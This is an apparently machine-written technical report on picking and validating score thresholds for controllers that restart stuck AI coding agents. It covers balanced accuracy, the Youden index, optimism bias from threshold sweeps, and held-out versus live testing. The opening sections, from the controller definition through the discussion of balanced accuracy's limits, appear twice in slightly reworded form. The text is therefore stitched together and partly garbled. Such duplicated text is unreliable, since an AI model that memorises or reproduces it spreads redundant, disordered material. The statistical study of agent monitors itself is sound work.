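# Controller thresholds chosen on past data and their validation on new data

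## Controllers, thresholds and balanced accuracy

A controller is a rule that monitors a running system and intervenes when some condition holds. The simplest kind computes one number, the score, from what it observes and acts as soon as the score reaches a fixed value, the threshold. Smoke alarms work this way, and so do many of the programs that engineers wrap around AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns by searching, running code and reading the results. When an agent gets stuck, a controller can stop it, restart it, hand the task to a stronger model or ask a person. A common way to choose the threshold is to try every value on old runs with known outcomes and keep the one that would have separated the bad runs from the good ones most accurately. How far to trust the accuracy of a threshold chosen this way is an old problem in medical testing, and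 most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A team runs a coding agent and suspects that many of its runs repeat the same steps without making progress. A judge model gives every turn a stagnation score between 0 and 1. A controller averages the scores from the last five turns and restarts the agent from a clean state when the average reaches a threshold. The team has 40 runs recorded before the controller existed, of which 20 failed and 20 succeeded. All 40 ran to the end without interference, so the team knows how each one turned out without a restart.

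In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model scores each turn from the second onward on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, where 0.6 means a strategy only superficially different from an earlier one and 1.0 means an essentially verbatim copy of an action that already failed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists signals that take less computation, including a cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two numerical representations are) above 0.95 between consecutive actions, and a progress metric, such as the number of passing tests, that has not improved for N steps. One of its remedies is to summarise progress and restart the loop with a fresh context. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes a controller that chooses between continuing, intervening and stopping. Its stopping condition is given in words,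 as document novelty near zero over many iterations with several interventions tried and none successful, which leaves open how near zero the novelty must be.

### The confusion table

Suppose the team first tries a threshold of 0.5. The controller would have restarted exactly those recorded runs whose five-turn average peaked at 0.5 or higher, so the team finds each run's peak. The team then compares whether each run would have been restarted with whether it failed, and counts the results in a confusion table. A "positive" is a run that fails, because the alarm is meant to detect failure.

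| | Run failed | Run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Peak score 0.5 or more (restart) | 17 true positives | 6 false positives |
| Peak score below 0.5 (leave alone) | 3 false negatives | 14 true negatives |

Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, define sensitivity as the proportion of people with the target condition who test positive, and specificity as the proportion without it who test negative. For the restart controller, sensitivity is the share of failed runs that set off the alarm, 17/20 = 0.85. Specificity is the share of successful runs that the alarm leaves alone, 14/20 = 0.70. Balanced accuracy is their average:

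BA = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = (0.85 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.775.

Much of the medical literature uses the Youden index instead, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2·BA − 1 = 0.55.

Youden's J is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Balanced accuracy carries the same information on a different scale, so the same threshold maximises both. Since 1 minus the specificity is the false-positive rate, J is also the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) uses these two rates to describe alarms that restart coding agents: how often the alarm sounds on attempts that would fail if they continued, and how often on attempts that would succeed.

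### Why people average the two rates

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a rule gets right, depends heavily on how common each class is. *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018) writes the dependence out. If π is the share of positives, then

accuracy = sensitivity · π + specificity · (1 − π).

With classes in a ratio of 75 to 25, a classifier that always predicts the more common class scores 75% even though it cannot distinguish the two. Balanced accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity equally, replacing the class proportions π and 1 − π with one half. A rule that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, or the reverse, so it scores 0.5 whatever the mix. With k classes, such a rule scores 1/k, as *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) points out.

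*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) gives a short proof that balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy once each positive case counts N/(2n) times and each negative case N/(2(N − n)) times, where N is the number of cases and n the number of positives. In the team's 40 runs both weights are 1, so the two accuracies are equal. The 0.5 threshold gets 31 of the 40 runs right, which again gives 0.775. If only 100 of 1,000 runs failed, each failure would count 5 times and each success about 0.56 times, so one missed failure would count as much as nine needless restarts. A controller that never intervenes would have a plain accuracy of 0.9 on those runs and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

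The same effect appears in real agent monitors. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes two detectors that feed a controller, one that detects when the agent is stuck and one that detects when it reaches a milestone. Their accuracies are almost equal, at 93.9% and 94.1%, but the milestone detector finds only 64.9% of milestones, and four in ten of its reports are wrong. Its accuracy is still high because milestones are sparse.

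Balanced accuracy assumes that missing a given share of the failures is exactly as bad as interrupting the same share of the successes. But restarting a run that was about to succeed may do far more harm, or far less, than letting a failing one continue. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many alarms will be false in practice. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 each, the 1,000 runs above would produce 80 correct restarts and 180 mistaken ones. I therefore consider it no more than a convenient default for a first look.

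## Controllers, thresholds and balanced accuracy

A controller is a rule that monitors a running system and intervenes when some condition holds. In the simplest design, it computes a single score from what it observes and acts as soon as the score reaches a fixed threshold. Smoke alarms work this way. So do many of the programs that engineers wrap around AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns by searching, running code and reading the results. When an agent gets stuck, a controller can stop it, restart it, hand the task to a stronger model or ask a person. A common way to choose the threshold is to try every value on old runs with known outcomes and keep the one that would have separated the bad runs from the good ones most accurately. How far to trust the accuracy of a threshold chosen this way is an old problem in medical testing, and most of the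 vocabulary comes from that field.

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A team runs a coding agent and suspects that many of its runs repeat the same steps without making progress. A judge model gives every turn a stagnation score between 0 and 1, the controller averages the scores of the last five turns, and when that average reaches the threshold, the controller restarts the agent from a clean state. The team has 40 recorded runs from before the controller existed. All 40 ran to the end without interference; 20 failed and 20 succeeded.

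In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model grades each turn from the second onward on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, where 0.6 means a strategy that differs only superficially from an earlier one and 1.0 means an essentially verbatim copy of an action that already failed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists signals that take less compute, including a cosine similarity above 0.95 between consecutive actions (a measure of how alike their numerical representations are) and a progress metric, such as the number of passing tests, that has not improved for N steps. One of its remedies is to summarise progress and restart the loop with a fresh context. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes a controller that chooses between continuing, intervening and stopping. It stops when document novelty has been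 near zero over many iterations and several interventions have failed to raise it, but this condition does not specify how close to zero novelty must be.

### The confusion table

Suppose the team first tries a threshold of 0.5. It finds the highest five-turn average in each recorded run, because the controller would have restarted exactly those runs where this peak was 0.5 or more. The team then makes a confusion table by counting runs according to whether the controller would have restarted them and whether they failed. "Positive" here means a run that fails, because the alarm is meant to detect failure.

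| | Run failed | Run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Peak score 0.5 or more (restart) | 17 true positives | 6 false positives |
| Peak score below 0.5 (leave alone) | 3 false negatives | 14 true negatives |

Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, define sensitivity as the proportion of people with the target condition who test positive, and specificity as the proportion without it who test negative. For the restart controller, sensitivity is the share of failed runs that set off the alarm, 17/20 = 0.85. Specificity is the share of successful runs that the alarm leaves alone, 14/20 = 0.70. Balanced accuracy is their average:

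BA = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = (0.85 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.775.

Much of the medical literature uses the Youden index instead, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2·BA − 1 = 0.55.

J is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, because the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) use the same two rates to describe alarms that restart coding agents. The true-positive rate is how often the alarm sounds on attempts that would fail if they continued, and the false-positive rate is how often it sounds on attempts that would succeed.

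### Why people average the two rates

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a rule gets right, depends heavily on how common each class is. *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018) writes the dependence out. If π is the share of positives, then

accuracy = sensitivity · π + specificity · (1 − π).

When classes are in a ratio of 75 to 25, a classifier that always predicts the more common class scores 75% accuracy without having learned anything. Balanced accuracy replaces the class proportions, π and 1 − π, with one half each. A rule that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, or the reverse, so it scores 0.5 whatever the class proportions. For k classes, the corresponding baseline is 1/k (*Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces*, 2020).

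*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) gives a short proof that balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy once each positive case counts N/(2n) times and each negative case N/(2(N − n)) times, where N is the number of cases and n the number of positives. In the team's 40 runs both weights are 1, so the two measures are equal. The 0.5 threshold gets 31 of the 40 runs right, so its plain accuracy is also 0.775. If only 100 of 1,000 runs failed, each failure would count 5 times and each success about 0.56 times, so one missed failure would weigh as much as nine needless restarts. A controller that never intervened would have a plain accuracy of 0.9 on those runs and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

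Real agent monitors show the same effect. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes two detectors that feed a controller, one for steps where the agent is stuck and one for steps where it reaches a milestone. Their accuracies are almost equal, at 93.9% and 94.1%. But milestones are sparse, and the milestone detector finds only 64.9% of them, while four in ten of its reports are wrong. Accuracy alone would make the two detectors look equally good.

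Balanced accuracy treats missing a given share of the failures as just as bad as interrupting the same share of the successes, which is a value judgement. Restarting a run that was about to succeed may do far more harm, or far less, than letting one that will fail continue. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many alarms will be false in practice. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.80, the 1,000 runs above would produce 80 correct restarts and 180 mistaken ones.

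### Sweeping the threshold

The team sweeps the threshold by repeating the calculation for every value the score takes. The peaks, rounded to one decimal, take nine distinct values across the 40 runs. The second and third columns count the runs whose peak was exactly the row's value, and the remaining columns describe a controller that restarts at that value or above.

| Threshold | Failed runs at this score | Successful runs at this score | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Sensitivity | Specificity | BA |
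|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.575 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 19 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.650 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.800** |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.750 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.650 |
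| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.575 |

Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Under equal weights, going from 0.5 to 0.6 improves balanced accuracy because the controller misses one more failure but spares two more successes. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 reduces it because the controller misses four more failures and spares only two more successes. Balanced accuracy therefore peaks at a threshold of 0.6, where it is 0.80 and the Youden index is 0.60.

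The threshold of 0.6 beat 0.5 by only 0.025 in balanced accuracy, which is the effect of a single run when each class has 20. If one of the two successful runs that peaked at 0.5 had peaked at 0.4 instead, the two thresholds would have tied. If both had, 0.5 would have won with a balanced accuracy of 0.825.

The procedure is routine. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* calls Youden's index (J) one of the oldest and most widely used ways to set a cutoff, and gives alternatives that maximise the product of sensitivity and specificity or minimise the distance to a perfect test. On the team's 40 runs, these alternatives also give 0.6. The developers of *UCtracker*, a DNA-based test for urothelial cancer, computed J at all possible cutoffs and used the cutoff with the highest J as their final decision threshold. Standard software automates the search.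 *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*, an example from the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, classifies 768 diabetes records, 268 of them positive. Tuning for balanced accuracy moves the threshold from the default of 0.5 to about 0.32 on average. On data not used for tuning, balanced accuracy rises from 0.724 to 0.744 and plain accuracy falls from 0.771 to 0.740. The scikit-learn developers add that balanced accuracy may not be the right metric for a given problem.

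### Retrospective and prospective tests

If the team now reports that it "validated the threshold retrospectively", that could mean several things. Medical researchers have had the same trouble with the word for decades. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007), in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, call "prospective" and "retrospective" ill defined and list competing usages. Some people treat "prospective" as a synonym for a cohort study, which follows a group over time, while others use it to mean that data collection came after the idea for the study. They advise researchers to define the words or avoid them, and above all to describe exactly how and when they collected the data. An example in *Reporting Recommendations for Tumor Marker Prognostic Studies (REMARK)* uses both words in one sentence, describing a retrospective analysis of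 tumour samples from patients whom earlier trials had enrolled prospectively.

For a controller, it helps to drop both words and ask when the threshold was fixed, when the runs took place, and whether the controller actually ran.

The trouble with sweeps depends mostly on whether the team fixed the 0.6 threshold before it saw the outcomes used to judge it, or picked 0.6 because of those outcomes. The STARD checklist has separate items for whether data were collected prospectively and whether each cut-off was "pre-specified" or "exploratory". A study can therefore be prospective in the STARD sense even if the researchers chose its threshold at the end. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the 2025 edition for artificial intelligence, keeps the same wording. According to *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy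 studies in endodontics*, the distinction matters because researchers who explore cut-offs and maximise performance in the analysis risk overestimating the test. Late choices are common in at least some fields. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of 18 studies of one blood marker, found that 16 apparently set their cut-offs after the fact.

The team could choose the threshold by sweeping on half of its 40 runs and then test it on the other half. Nobody would have seen the test outcomes in advance, but both halves would come from the same weeks, agent version and mix of tasks. Runs that the team collects after fixing the threshold come from the system as it is by then.

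A team can compute from records which runs a controller with a threshold of 0.6 would have restarted, or it can switch the controller on and let it restart runs. The team can observe what a restarted agent does next only if the controller is on.

| Kind of test | When the team fixes the threshold | Age of the runs | Does the controller act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample sweep | After seeing the outcomes | Older than the threshold | No |
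| Held-out test | Before seeing the held-out outcomes | Older than the threshold | No |
| Replay | Before or after | Older or newer | No |
| Live test of a frozen threshold | Before any of the runs | Newer than the threshold | Yes |

The term "replay" applies only to the question in the last column. The in-sample sweep is itself a replay of alarms, but a replay on new runs with a frozen threshold is much better evidence. Jain and Vedam's study comes close to this. Their rule restarts an agent after a set number of model calls. They chose a cutoff of 16 calls on an initial set of attempts and fixed it before they saw the outcomes of 60 further attempts on unseen tasks. They call this stage prospective, which is accurate in that they fixed the threshold before seeing the new data. But the new attempts had a horizon of 30 calls, so the results for a 16-call cutoff apparently came from replay.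 Conversely, a team that runs its controller live at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and then reports the best of the three has real restarts but chose its threshold after seeing the outcomes.

Held-out tests depend more on the researchers' discipline than on the split itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how language models explain themselves, divided its items into a development part for building each method, a selection part for freezing the remaining choices, and a test part that was analysed only once. The researchers could revise a method if it failed during development, but not in response to a test result.

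### Candidate thresholds

After the sweep, 0.6 is a candidate threshold, because someone chose it using the same data on which it performs well, and nobody has yet tried it on other data. The team can say that 0.6 separated these 40 runs better than any other value in the table, which is a decent reason to test it before 0.3. But the team cannot yet claim that its controller has a balanced accuracy of 0.80. That figure is the best result of a search, measured on the data that the search used, so it will tend to be too high, an error that statisticians call optimism. The candidate has no performance figure until it is tested on other runs. It may not even be the best threshold for the agent's runs in general, since different results on two runs could have made 0.5 the best value in the table.

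*Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) describes a simulation study in which the researchers needed a rule that seldom fires when there is nothing to find. They picked its threshold on 140 simulated cases of this kind, checked it on 500 separate ones, and validated it on 400 more. The rule produced no false activations in any of the three groups. The result from the first group is not evidence that the rule works, because the researchers set the threshold at the highest score in that group. The rule could have fired in the validation group, so the result there supports the claim that the false-activation rate is at most 1.3%, at 99.5% confidence.

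A threshold chosen on past data can be tested on new data without changing its value. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, propose a small audit that tells a team whether to recalibrate, rescore or withhold a new version of a language model that grades research proposals. They state that they formalised the audit's thresholds after some of their data already existed, then froze them and applied them to two later pairs of models. The agreement they found on those pairs is thin evidence about the thresholds, but agreement on the earlier data would have shown little more than how the thresholds were chosen.

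## Why the best threshold on observed data looks better than it is

In the team's sweep, the threshold of 0.6 had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.80. If the team had chosen 0.6 before looking at any outcomes, that estimate would be noisy but unbiased. With 20 runs per class and a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, its standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 0.06, and the errors would average out over many such samples. Choosing the threshold after seeing the outcomes biases the estimate upward.

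Suppose two thresholds both have a true balanced accuracy of 0.75, and each scores either 0.70 or 0.80 on a sample, with equal chance and independently of the other. In three cases out of four, at least one scores 0.80, and the team picks one that does. The chosen threshold's score therefore averages 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.775. Its true accuracy is still 0.75, and the extra 0.025 comes entirely from using the same sample to choose the threshold and to score it.

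Let obs(t) be the balanced accuracy of threshold t on the recorded runs, and true(t) its balanced accuracy over infinitely many runs of the same kind. Let w be the threshold with the highest obs(t) in the sweep, and b the threshold with the highest true(t).

1. For any threshold fixed in advance, obs(t) averages out to true(t). This holds for b, even though nobody knows which threshold b is.
2. In every sample obs(w) is at least as high as obs(b), because w has the highest observed value of all.
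3. Averaged over samples, then, obs(w) is at least true(b).

On average, the highest score in the sweep is at least as high as the true score of the best threshold.

The errors of thresholds tested on the same runs are far from independent. The team's thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 treat 37 of the 40 runs identically, so they share most of their error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one scores higher. This makes the bias smaller than it would be for independent thresholds, but doesn't remove it. Leeflang (2008), in *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, describes the effect on the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity for every threshold. In a small study, the observed curve lies above the true one in some places and below it in others. The sweep picks the point farthest above the diagonal, which usually lies above the true curve.

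### Optimism and the loss from a misplaced threshold

The optimism in the winner's figure is obs(w) − true(w). It splits into two parts:

optimism = overshoot + loss

overshoot = obs(w) − true(b)

loss = true(b) − true(w)

Suppose the best possible threshold would truly reach 0.76, and the team's threshold of 0.6 truly reaches 0.74. The sweep reported 0.80, so the optimism is 0.06. Of this, 0.04 is overshoot, the amount by which the reported value exceeds the best true value, and 0.02 is the loss from not choosing the best threshold. Only the overshoot can be negative, which can happen in an unlucky sample but, by the argument above, not on average.

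The two parts need different remedies. Testing 0.6 on fresh runs gives the team an unbiased estimate of 0.74, which removes the optimism from the reported result. But the controller still runs at a threshold that performs 2 points worse than the best one. Recovering those 2 points requires choosing a better threshold, which usually takes more data.

### A score that carries no information

Suppose the judge model had assigned its stagnation scores at random. Every threshold would then have a true balanced accuracy of 0.5, the loss would be zero, and any balanced accuracy above 0.5 in the sweep would be overshoot. This overshoot can be calculated exactly.

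The reason comes from the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Youden's J at a threshold is the share of successful runs below it minus the share of failed runs below it. The largest J is therefore the widest gap between the two classes' cumulative distributions, which is the test's statistic, as *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) explains. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) credits the connection to a 1976 paper by Gail and Green. The controller restarts a run only when its score is high, so the gap counts in one direction only. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) matches this one-sided J to the one-sided form of the test.

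To compute the average highest J for a useless score, we order n failed and n successful runs, with no ties, from the highest score to the lowest. We start with a threshold above all of them and lower it past one run at a time. Each failed run it passes adds 1/n to J, and each successful run subtracts 1/n. J therefore follows a walk that starts at zero, moves up and down in equal steps, and ends at zero. The sweep reports the highest point of that walk. J doesn't change between observed scores, so there is no need to try values there. The empirical method in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* also searches only the observed values.

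Two failed (F) and two successful (S) runs can be ordered by score in six ways, all equally likely if the score is useless. FFSS makes the score look perfect, with a best balanced accuracy of 1. FSFS, FSSF and SFFS each give 0.75. SFSF and SSFF each give 0.5, which the team gets by never restarting. The best balanced accuracy of a useless score therefore averages 0.708.

For larger n, counting walks takes one trick. Take any walk that reaches a height of k steps, and reverse every step after it first gets there. It now ends at 2k instead of zero, and every walk that ends at 2k comes from exactly one of the original walks. A walk that ends at 2k has n + k upward steps, so there are C(2n, n+k) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives

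P(best J ≥ k/n) = C(2n, n+k) / C(2n, n).

Adding these probabilities for k from 1 to n, and dividing by n, gives the mean:

mean of best J = (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / (2n).

In terms of balanced accuracy, the two formulas give these values.

| Runs per class | Average best balanced accuracy | Chance of 0.60 or more | Chance of 0.70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 68% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.59 | 46% | 4% |
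| 100 | 0.54 | 2% | less than one in a million |

Rounding the scores merges neighbouring thresholds and can only lower the maximum, so a team that rounds to one decimal would see slightly less.

The team's stagnation score almost certainly carries some information about failure, because a useless score would reach a best balanced accuracy of 0.80 with 20 runs per class in only about one of 1,800 samples. That is a much weaker claim than saying the score's balanced accuracy is 0.80. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* points out that the Youden index measures effect size without adjusting for sample size. With 20 runs per class, a useless score would reach a best balanced accuracy of 0.60 nearly half the time, so that result is weak evidence of a real effect, but with 100 runs per class it is fairly strong evidence.

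### Trying many scores

Teams rarely stop at one score. They also try token counts, error messages, the similarity of successive actions, or the judge model with another prompt, and they sweep each one. Suppose a team tries 20 useless scores that are independent of each other, with 20 runs per class. Each has a 4.05% chance of reaching 0.70, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.0405)²⁰ ≈ 0.56.

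The team would therefore find a score with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 or better more than half the time, and the best of the 20 would average almost exactly 0.70. Readers could not tell this from the winning score's sweep alone, so they need to know how many scores the team tried, including those it dropped early.

Real candidates overlap, which makes the effect smaller. Averages of the same stagnation score over four, five and six turns would mostly raise the alarm on the same runs, so trying all three inflates the best result only slightly more than trying one. Candidates based on unrelated signals overlap less, so the effect is closer to the calculated size.

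### A score that works

The useless score is an extreme case that few people would knowingly deploy. Suppose instead that a score separates the classes, with normally distributed scores that have mean 0 for successful runs, mean 2 for failed runs, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. These scores are in units of standard deviations, unlike the team's scale from 0 to 1. Leeflang's basic simulation uses the same distributions in other units, with means of 100 and 120 and a standard deviation of 10.

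If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then at threshold t

sensitivity = Φ(2 − t), specificity = Φ(t).

As in the team's sweep, raising the threshold improves balanced accuracy as long as the share of successes it additionally spares is larger than the share of failures it additionally misses. The best threshold is therefore where the two density curves cross. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) derives this condition by setting the slope of J to zero. Here the curves cross at t = 1, halfway between the means, where sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy are all 0.841.

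| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.816 | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.001 |
| 1.3 | 0.758 | 0.903 | 0.831 | 0.011 |
| 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.933 | 0.812 | 0.029 |
| 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.977 | 0.739 | 0.103 |

The curve of balanced accuracy is almost flat near its peak. Balanced accuracy falls by roughly 0.12 times the squared distance from the best threshold, while sensitivity and specificity change in direct proportion to the distance. Moving the threshold from 1.0 to 1.3 lowers balanced accuracy by only about 1 point but lowers sensitivity by 8 points. That means 8 more failing runs in every 100 that nobody restarts, and about 6 fewer interruptions per 100 successful runs.

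Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Joint Inference for Sensitivity and Specificity at the Youden-Optimal Cut-Off*, point out that medical markers can have the same Youden index but very different mixes of sensitivity and specificity. They also note that sensitivity and specificity are both estimated at one threshold chosen from the same data, so the errors in the two estimates depend on each other. This applies to any sweep. A threshold that is too high by chance lowers true sensitivity and raises true specificity. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate a joint region for the pair.

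### Why the winning threshold moves around

The flat top also explains why a different sample could easily have produced a different best threshold. Only runs with scores between 1.0 and 1.3 can help a sweep compare those two thresholds, since both treat all other runs alike. With 20 runs per class, that interval contains an average of 1.7 failed runs and 1.2 successful ones. The better threshold leads by less than half a run on average, and random variation in those counts is several times larger, so the sweep will often rank the two thresholds in the wrong order.

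The error in locating the best threshold shrinks slowly as the number of runs, n, grows. At a distance d from the best threshold, the true deficit in J is proportional to d². The noise in the comparison depends on the number of runs between the two thresholds, and its typical size is proportional to √(d/n). The sweep can distinguish the two thresholds only when the deficit exceeds the noise, which requires d to be at least about n^(−1/3), up to a constant. Halving the location error therefore takes eight times as many runs, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average, whose error shrinks as n^(−1/2).

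The result goes back to Hsieh and Turnbull (1996), who in *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* compared how fast two estimators of the Youden cutoff converge. According to Yuan, Li and Wu (2020), in *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point*, Hsieh and Turnbull showed that both converge more slowly than n^(−1/2). Martínez-Camblor and Pardo-Fernández (2019), in *The Youden Index in the Generalized Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Context*, state the cube-root rate explicitly in a proof modelled on Hsieh and Turnbull's. Their proof covers a wider class of rules, in which very low scores can count as positive along with very high ones.

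Martínez-Camblor and Pardo-Fernández also note that the observed maximum of J is biased upward and that the bias falls as n^(−2/3). They call it negligible in the limit but "relevant for small and moderate sample sizes". Applying the same limit to the two normal distributions gives approximate averages for all the quantities discussed so far. The last three columns are in points of balanced accuracy.

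| Runs per class | Standard deviation of the chosen threshold | Overshoot | Loss | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The row for 20 runs applies a large-sample formula to a small sample, but the overestimate agrees fairly well with Leeflang's simulations. In those, median sensitivity and specificity were 6 percentage points too high at that size and 2 points too high at 100 per class.

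In every row, the overshoot is three times the loss. This holds for any score with a smoothly rounded peak, not only for normal distributions. In the limit, the average overshoot is proportional to the curvature of the peak raised to the power −1/3, so 1% more curvature lowers it by a third of 1%. The overshoot is also the maximum, over all thresholds, of noise minus a penalty, where the penalty is the curvature times the squared distance from the best threshold. Raising the curvature by 1% therefore lowers the average overshoot by 1% of the average penalty at the chosen threshold. That average penalty is the loss, so the loss is a third of the overshoot. About three quarters of the optimism is performance that no threshold had, and the rest is performance that a better threshold would have delivered.

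The same approximation gives a larger overshoot for a weaker score. With 20 runs per class, two normal distributions whose best balanced accuracy is truly 0.75 would on average give a highest observed balanced accuracy slightly above 0.80, which is about what the team found. This is a rough guide, since nobody knows whether the team's scores are close to normal, but I find a true value of 0.75 more plausible than 0.80.

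*Optimal cut-point definition in biomarkers* studies outcomes that are only partly observed because follow-up ends too soon, and its simulation shows that the estimated cutpoint can be far from the best one. In the weakest scenario, the best cutpoint was 0.25 and the true J was 0.2. The Youden cutpoint, which maximises balanced accuracy, had a root-mean-square error of 0.57 with a sample of 50, more than twice the best cutpoint itself, and 0.35 with a sample of 400. Maximising the product of sensitivity and specificity gave smaller errors of 0.37 and 0.17 at the same sample sizes, and minimising the distance to a perfect test gave 0.31 and 0.15. So some of the instability comes from choosing to maximise balanced accuracy.

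The standard bootstrap can give the team only a rough idea of how unstable 0.6 is. The team would draw 40 runs at random from its 40, allowing repeats, sweep the thresholds on the new sample and record the winner, then repeat this a thousand times. Widely scattered winners would be a useful warning, but the middle 95% of them do not make a valid 95% confidence interval. *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) explains that the standard bootstrap is inconsistent for estimates that converge at this rate, because the average shape of the resampled curve around its peak differs from that of the original problem, however much data there is.

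Stronger assumptions about the scores restore the faster convergence rate. Yuan and colleagues assume that the ratio of the two densities has a known form with a few unknown parameters, so their estimated cutoff converges at n^(−1/2). de Paula and colleagues fit a family of skewed distributions to each class and derive a formula for the uncertainty of the cutoff. The formula divides by the slope of the cutoff's defining equation at the best threshold, so a flat peak, where this slope is small, gives a wide interval. They recommend checking the slope before reporting a cutoff. Both methods depend on the assumed shape being right, which is hard to establish with 20 runs per class.

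### What larger samples cure

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. If it were the only concern, an operator with 50,000 logged runs could sweep them and take the result at face value. A proof in *Biomarker combination based on the Youden index with and without gold standard* (2024) uses the fact that the observed distributions of the two classes converge to the true ones uniformly across all cutoffs, so the observed maximum of J approaches the true maximum.

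An inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956, and that Massart sharpened in 1990, says how fast. For n independent runs from one class, the chance that the observed cumulative distribution is off by more than ε at any score whatever is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With n runs in each of two classes, the chance that either distribution is off by more than ε is at most 4·exp(−2nε²). Otherwise, sensitivity and specificity are both within ε of the truth at every threshold, and so is their average. Setting the chance to 5% and solving gives

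ε = √(ln 80 / (2n)).

The bound ε is about 0.15 with 100 runs per class and 0.05 with about 880. It holds for every threshold at once, so it also holds for the chosen threshold, however the team found it. With 95% confidence, the optimism is therefore at most ε and the loss is at most 2ε, since in the worst case the sample overstates the chosen threshold's performance by ε and understates the best threshold's by ε.

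The bound is cautious. At 100 runs per class it allows 15 points, while the average optimism in the two-normals example was 2.4. Some of the difference is ordinary chance error, which would be about 5 points either way even for a threshold fixed in advance. The rest is there because the guarantee holds for any score and any threshold. A team that compares only a few settings can get a tighter bound. For the team's 20 runs per class, ε is 0.33, so the bound guarantees only that the threshold of 0.6 has a balanced accuracy of at least 0.47.

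The bound also assumes independent runs and a single score. Attempts at the same coding task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. For an archive of 50,000 attempts at 200 tasks, it may be much less. If the team picks the best of 20 scores, the bound at 100 runs per class rises from 15 points to 19.

A large archive does not, however, correct for differences between its runs and those on which the controller will operate. Suppose the two-normals score comes from an archive so large that the team knows the best threshold is 1.0. The developers then update the agent, and the new version writes longer explanations, which raises every run's score by 0.5. The score still separates failures from successes equally well, but the best threshold is now 1.5. At the old threshold, the controller interrupts 31% of successful runs instead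 of 16%. Balanced accuracy drops by only 3 points, to 0.812, because sensitivity has risen to 0.933.

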